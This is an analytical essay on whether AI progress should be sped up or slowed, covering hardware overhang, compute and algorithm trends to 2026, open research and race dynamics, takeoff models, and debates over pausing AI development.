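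In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) agreed that faster AI progress would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare". He thought technological and economic progress should probably be the main concern of anyone who cares only about the next few generations. But he gave people in the distant future nearly as much weight as people alive now, and there will be far more of them. He therefore thought understanding how AI would develop was probably more important than getting it sooner.

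Even someone who cares only about people alive today may have a reason to wait for superintelligence, as in Bostrom's 2026 model. Suppose superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrived today, and would otherwise end nearly all deaths. The expected share of survivors is then 90%. If 1% of people die during a year's wait, but safety research in that year cuts the risk to 9%, the expected share is 0.99 × 0.91, or 90.1%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point or more. Nobody had measured how much a year of research would lower it.

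### Protection from other dangers

In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) tried to calculate whether earlier AI would make human extinction less likely. He wrote it on the blog of GiveWell, a charity adviser, for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was deciding which areas of science to support. He had sometimes heard that speeding up AI would be harmful because too little safety work had been done, and he wanted to weigh that harm against the protection AI might bring.

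Beckstead used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. He assumed that these other risks would become negligible once people had developed advanced AI safely, so each year by which AI came sooner would remove 0.165 points of other risk. Speeding up AI by a year would therefore make humanity safer if it raised the 5-point risk from AI by less than 0.165 points, a relative increase of 3.3%.

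In Beckstead's example, twenty more years of safety research would halve the AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk, so hurrying would help slightly. Someone who counts only living people would also want to hurry, since the added risk is far below one percentage point a year.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with other risks. The table shows how much AI risk could rise, in relative terms, for each year gained before the increase outweighed the reduction in other risks.

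| AI risk compared with all other extinction risks | Break-even increase in AI risk per year gained |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 11.76% |
| 5 to 14, as in the survey | 3.29% |
| Equally large | 1.18% |
| Three times as large | 0.39% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% |

In Beckstead's illustration, each lost year of research raises the AI risk by 2.5% of its original size. Speeding up AI then helps only if all the other dangers combined are more than about twice as large as the danger from AI. The essayist Brian Tomasik thought AI was close to ten times as dangerous as everything else, so by his estimate, speeding it up would still do more harm than good in the model. He added that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should oppose faster AI even if it makes extinction less likely. Advanced AI would probably spread through space, and he found it plausible that this would increase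 suffering.

Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates and concluded that the net effect was unclear. He noted that other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. For example, if AI is due in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, speeding up AI gives no extra protection against nanotechnology, because AI will come first anyway. He mentioned hardware overhang only among the considerations he had not modelled. Faster AI progress could change how advanced computers and robots are when AI arrives, and so how powerful the first AI is.

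An AI that works as intended may also fail to provide the protection. In his paper on openness, Bostrom agreed that superintelligence could prevent catastrophes from synthetic biology, nuclear war or nanotechnology, but he was less sure that it would do so if several rival powers had it. They might use it to invent weapons that are cheap to build and almost impossible to defend against. The more groups had such a weapon, the more likely one of them would eventually use it, perhaps by accident. In that case, developing AI sooner would also hasten these new dangers.

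### Speeding up everything

Beckstead's calculation covers faster AI with other technologies developing on their old schedule. Christiano had already written in 2013 that speeding up everything equally would be neutral. In 2014 he argued more fully that nearly all the dangers that could permanently ruin the future come from people developing new technology. Faster progress makes people better at coping with these dangers, but it also brings the dangers closer at almost the same rate. If the world of 1800 had suddenly turned into the world of 1900, people would have had a much better nineteenth century, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years sooner.

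Faster growth also would not make people in the distant future much richer, because growth has to stop eventually. To show how soon, Christiano cited Hanson's calculation that if the economy kept growing at just 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, every atom in the galaxy would have to become about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as modern society.

In 2013 Christiano also argued that growth would leave people better prepared at each level of technology. By 2014 he found such effects interesting but thought the arguments for them were speculative. He didn't discuss hardware overhang.

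A commenter objected that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens, doesn't depend on human progress, so people should be as advanced as possible when they occur. Christiano put the total risk from these at less than 0.01% a year. The commenter replied that 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. That is correct, but making all progress happen one year sooner avoids only about one year of exposure, or 0.01 percentage points of risk.

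In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord later argued that speeding up everything could be harmful. If an outside event, such as the sun burning out, will end humanity, then making all progress happen a year sooner gives people an extra year at the most advanced stage. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through a nuclear war, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year. Ord did not try to judge which kind of ending is more likely.

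These arguments don't settle whether people should speed up AI alone, because that would change the order in which technologies arrive. Christiano thought the order in which knowledge advances was about ten times as important as its overall pace. If AI alone were sped up, it could arrive before dangerous biotechnology that it might help control, but also before the safety research it needs.

### Open research and the leader's advantage

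Any developer could help speed up AI by publishing its code and ideas. By 2016 most leading AI companies published much of their research, and the newly founded OpenAI had included "open" in its name. Bostrom asked whether even more openness would be good for the world.

Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI only modestly. Releasing existing code lets more people use it at little cost, but so much was already public that the gain would be small. The effect on new research was harder to predict. If a law or social norm pushed every firm to publish, some might invest less because they could no longer profit from exclusive knowledge, but researchers would duplicate less work and firms would spend less on patents. He thought AI was more likely to speed up if a single developer chose to be more open, particularly in basic research.

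A modest gain in speed would do little to reduce an overhang. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and openness brings the software forward by one year, the overhang is about 30% smaller. Bostrom was interested in how spare hardware would affect who wins, and did not offer this reduction as a reason for openness.

If everyone can use the same algorithms, the developers with the most computing power and data have the advantage. When hardware is scarce, openness therefore favours governments and rich companies. During a hardware overhang, many groups have enough computing power, and the winner may be whoever adds the last missing idea to what others have published. Openness would then make a small group more likely to control the future.

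Bostrom explained this with a deliberately simple model in which AI requires several key ideas and each researcher has the same chance of finding any of them. If a researcher working alone has a 10% chance of finding a given idea in the time available, a team of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If AI needs three ideas and nobody publishes, the team has a 28% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance, so the team is about 280 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the ideas, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, and its chance is the same as the chance that at least one of ten researchers working separately succeeds.

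Openness would also let rivals stay close behind the leader, which Bostrom considered more important than its effect on the speed of AI development. He imagined an AI that is ready except for a safety mechanism that takes six more months to design, install and test. A developer with a long lead could wait, but in a close race, a developer that waited would lose the lead to someone less careful. The same could happen to a developer whose safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

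Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had said that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepted that a close race would make it harder for one developer to keep all the benefits. But he doubted that many AIs would keep one another under control, because they might all have the same flaw if developers built them from the same public code. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. Krakovna thought many were right to fear a concentration of power.

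Bostrom himself thought the value of openness depended on what developers shared. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good for both living people and future generations. Openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities would mostly help society in the short run, but could later make the race so close that the winner had no time for safety. He thought faster AI progress would benefit living people but had an uncertain effect on the long-term future. He suspected that AI safety research was growing faster than the rest of the field. If that growth did not depend on how fast AI advanced, slower progress would give safety researchers time to catch up.

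## How the early assumptions compare with AI as it developed

Between 2008 and 2016, writers had to guess what would hold AI back and how much hardware the first capable program would need. The AI that companies have built since then consists mostly of language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. The record to late 2026 shows how developers have used their hardware and what made the models improve. It can't show how a takeoff goes, because people still dispute whether any such model is as capable as a person.

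### Software or hardware?

*Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips have improved much more slowly, with the computing power that a dollar buys rising 49% a year since 2023, or doubling every 1.7 years.

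Higher spending therefore contributed far more than better chips. If chips have improved by 49% a year since 2020, they account for a factor of about ten. Developers got the remaining factor of about a thousand by buying more chips and running them for longer. The usual overhang calculation leaves out this growth in spending, because it holds the budget fixed while chips improve.

Large companies could presumably have paid for much bigger training runs in 2020 than anyone attempted, so some capacity went unused. They took it up over several years, as the results from each model convinced them to pay for a larger one. This looks more like Hanson's prediction that developers would gradually learn to use idle hardware than like the sudden jolt Yudkowsky described. It also fits the possibility Yudkowsky conceded in December 2008, that an AI might already be using huge amounts of hardware before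 it could redesign itself.

Software has improved quickly too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho measures this by how much less computation is needed each year to train a model to a given ability. His best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used, and researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. In one fairly clear case, a small OpenAI model did substantially better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after the same amount of training computation, which works out to a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

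Some of the best software ideas bring large gains only on large computers, so a tenfold gain from software does not necessarily outweigh the fivefold growth in computing. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, though this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Most of that factor came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from.

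Sandberg said in 2010 that the necessary inventions were rare, and this evidence supports him. But once researchers had the transformer, progress depended largely on how much computing they could afford, as Moravec would have expected. AI seems to have gone from software-limited to mostly hardware-limited, and comparing the two as separate worlds leaves out this change. The shift is incomplete, since Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

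### Training a model and running it

In Sandberg's early, gradual case, the computer that creates an AI is the same size as the one that runs it, with no hardware left for a second copy. For language models, the two sizes are very different, because training involves trillions of words and answering a question usually involves a few thousand. Among the early writers, Moravec came closest to this distinction when he described factories where large computers trained the programs for small robots.

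Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how large the difference can be. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of copies that the same machines could run afterwards is

copies = (*C* × *u*) ÷ (*T* × *k* × *v*)

where *C* is the 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The other values below are round-number assumptions, not figures from xAI:

- Training lasted *T* = 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
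- The model needs *k* = 2 × 10¹² operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.
- Each copy produces *v* = 10 tokens a second, faster than a person talks.
- The machines are only a tenth as efficient at running the model as at training it, so *u* = 0.1.

The machines can run about 290,000 copies of Grok 4. That number falls to 29,000 if each token takes ten times as many operations, and to 2,900 if each copy must also write ten times as many tokens to think as fast as a person. Grok 4 can't do everything a person can, but developers who made a human-level AI in the same way would start with thousands of copies, even if the training had used every chip they could afford.

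Shulman and Sandberg's forecast still holds in a weaker form. If developers enlarge a model and its training data in the same proportion, a training run with 100 times as much computing produces a model ten times as big, which needs about ten times as much computing per token. Finishing the larger run in the same time takes 100 times as much hardware, which can run about ten times as many copies of the larger model as the original hardware could run of the smaller one. An AI that arrives early, on less hardware, would therefore still start with fewer copies. But developing the software sooner would not bring the number close to one, and the prospect of such a gentle start was what made early arrival attractive.

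Developers also have hardware beyond what the final training run needs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up a minority of computing costs in research and development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's working supply. The five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half of that supply. The rest went to smaller AI companies, scientific models, social media recommendation systems and other uses.

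These chips count toward an overhang under AI Impacts' definition, which includes hardware that people could divert to powerful AI, but they are already in use. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A developer who wanted another million copies would have to outbid current users or stop serving some of its own customers. The copies would be possible but expensive because of the opportunity cost Hanson pointed out.

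Copies also get cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about threefold, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. At fivefold a year, the budget that first paid for one copy would pay for 125 after three years. In Sandberg's early case, growth at the pace of Moore's law would give fewer than three copies over the same period. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar trend for the whole industry. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

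Even an AI that needed all its makers' hardware at first would soon run on less. This strengthens Shulman's 2008 argument, in which software improves on a fixed stock of machines, and weakens the argument he made with Sandberg in 2010.

### How success in AI brings more chips

Most of the early calculations assumed that hardware would improve independently of progress in AI. Bostrom, Loosemore and Goertzel, however, expected a working human-level AI to attract money for more machines. The money arrived much sooner than that. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

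Capital spending has kept growing. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) attributes most of it to AI.

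This feedback undermines the plan of hurrying software to shrink the overhang. Suppose extra research brings an AI forward by one year. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, a dollar then buys a third less computing than it would have a year later. But if companies respond to the advance by spending 84% more on chips than they otherwise would have, they end up with 1.84 ÷ 1.49 = 1.23 times as much new hardware as if the AI had come a year later. Nobody knows how much spending one advance causes, but in this example any increase above 49% would make the surplus larger.

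Over a few months, however, Shulman's assumption that hardware is fixed holds up well, as does Yudkowsky's comparison of waiting for new factories to the slow neutrons in a reactor. *Trends in AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, chip packaging and a shortage of fast memory limited production in 2025, and more money could not have removed those limits quickly.

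The growth may also run into financial limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five large technology companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investors have become uneasy. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day that October. New computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

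Leading developers can outgrow the industry for only a few years. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing and expand it by a third more each year than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. If human-level AI arrived then, its makers would find few other chips to rent, which is closer to what Sandberg imagined would happen if it arrived early. They could still switch their own machines from training to running copies of the AI.

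### How much research can run in parallel

The serial bottlenecks Sandberg described explain the long wait for an idea like the transformer better than they explain the progress since. Ho argues that much of that progress came from better training data, and companies have spent billions of dollars on such data. Many people can prepare data at once, so this work was easier to divide than Sandberg feared.

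A takeoff depends on how much faster research would go if AI systems did it. Forethought's 2025 model of this begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900. Forethought estimated from surveys and other evidence that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. The square-root rule used earlier to illustrate Sandberg's bottlenecks would give a 30-fold speedup from the same labour, so Forethought's median implies a smaller benefit from extra researchers.

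Forethought ran the model many times with different values, keeping the amount of hardware constant. The model assumes that software quality has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would at first make it double every 11 days. For progress to keep accelerating, *r* has to exceed 1. Forethought put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that it falls as software nears its physical limits.

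In about 60% of Forethought's runs, more than three years of AI progress fitted into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Three years of progress at recent rates is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in the computing used for training. Forethought calls the inputs guesswork, especially the estimate of how far AI progress is from its limits. Its forecast is slower than the days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible in 2014, but the speedup it describes wouldn't require new or idle chips.

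The model also assumes that research labour can keep making up for a lack of computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that it can't, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Economists describe such limits with the formula

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is computing and *L* is research labour, each equal to 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, then *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, so the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). A study of American manufacturing implies that ρ is −0.4, which would cap progress at about six times today's speed. If ρ is −0.2, the cap is 32. Shulman's 2008 equation has no such ceiling.

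Forethought argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. As algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so progress should already have slowed if it depended on experiments close to that size. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training computation by 100,000 within a year. Ho, who is more worried about a shortage of computing, gives a similar gain about a 15% chance. Their estimates are closer than readers might expect from their arguments, and both rely more on judgement than on data.

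Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, where the robot-factory example comes from, describes three possible outcomes, depending on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, an intelligence explosion goes ahead as in the standard models.
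- If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly.
- If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed research up without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Copies of an AI would be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share their records instantly. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to find out when extra agents stop helping. Until someone runs this experiment, Sandberg's claim about serial research remains plausible but untested.

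### What later writers made of the argument

In the 2020s the old forecast became a reason for a company to move quickly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, reported that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. He wrote that an early arrival would probably make the takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". This turns Shulman and Sandberg's comparison between possible worlds into advice, a step that the 2010 texts did not justify.

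Altman would have had a point if the supply of chips had grown independently of AI progress. At the 2.5-fold annual growth seen since 2024, an AI that arrived three years sooner would find new chips entering the market at about a sixteenth of the rate. But OpenAI's success helped to cause that growth. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related criticism in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, arguing that someone who wanted to avoid an overhang should not be trying to expand the supply of chips. Lovely later commented that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

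Yudkowsky and Soares also thought the rush for chips showed that Altman's argument was an excuse. An argument can be sound even if the person making it ignores it, so their other objection matters more. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that intelligence has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual, yet it happened too fast for other animals to adapt. Using all the hardware at every stage might therefore keep progress smooth but still too fast for people to adapt.

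Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, with no jump so far. This record neither confirms nor refutes the threshold argument. A steady rise in test scores could still carry AI past a point where its effects on the world change suddenly. The argument also weakens the 2010 forecast in a way that Sandberg did not consider, because it applies even without spare hardware.

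Before Bostrom warned in 2026 of a rush of progress after a pause in AI, some writers had already used this as an objection to pausing. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published later, argues in reply that a pause would also reduce demand for chips, research investment and the number of people entering the field, so AI would restart from a lower level than the old trend implies. It also argues that a rush does harm only if it uses up the surplus faster than AI would have advanced anyway in its last stage before superintelligence.

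A commenter disagreed and estimated the possible effect of a three-year pause. Chips would perform 64 times as well per dollar, algorithms would improve by a factor of 64, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much, so the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times as large. The figure for chips is much too high by Epoch AI's measurements, because a gain of 49% a year comes to a factor of only 3.3 over three years. The figure for algorithms is harder to judge. Ho's best guess would give a factor of 1,000 over the same period, but many of the gains he describes appear only when developers train larger models, which the pause would prevent.

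The size of the overhang after a pause depends largely on what the pause covers. Another commenter thought that capping only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models and researchers would keep improving the algorithms. A pause that also covered chip production and research would leave much less. Gwern's example of hard drives, whose prices never returned to their old trend after the Thai floods, is a small piece of evidence that lost progress doesn't always come back.

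Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for more evidence of this kind for AI Impacts. He considered technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. If the input keeps improving while work on the technology stops, the technology should leap forward when work resumes. AI Impacts summarises the answer as "No". The discussion mentions land speed records as a partial exception, but their rapid growth did not last. The American navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but a navy's size depends more on international politics than on technology.

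These cases weaken the general idea that a surplus of one input produces a sudden jump. They bear less directly on the overhang described between 2008 and 2016, which would come from a missing idea rather than a pause, and whose main effect would be to allow many copies of an AI at once. Vehicles with better engines, by contrast, still have to be built one at a time. A reader of AI Impacts added that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models. The growth of training computation since 2020 supports the view that computing power has been the limit. But most of that growth came from larger budgets, which a pause would not increase by itself.
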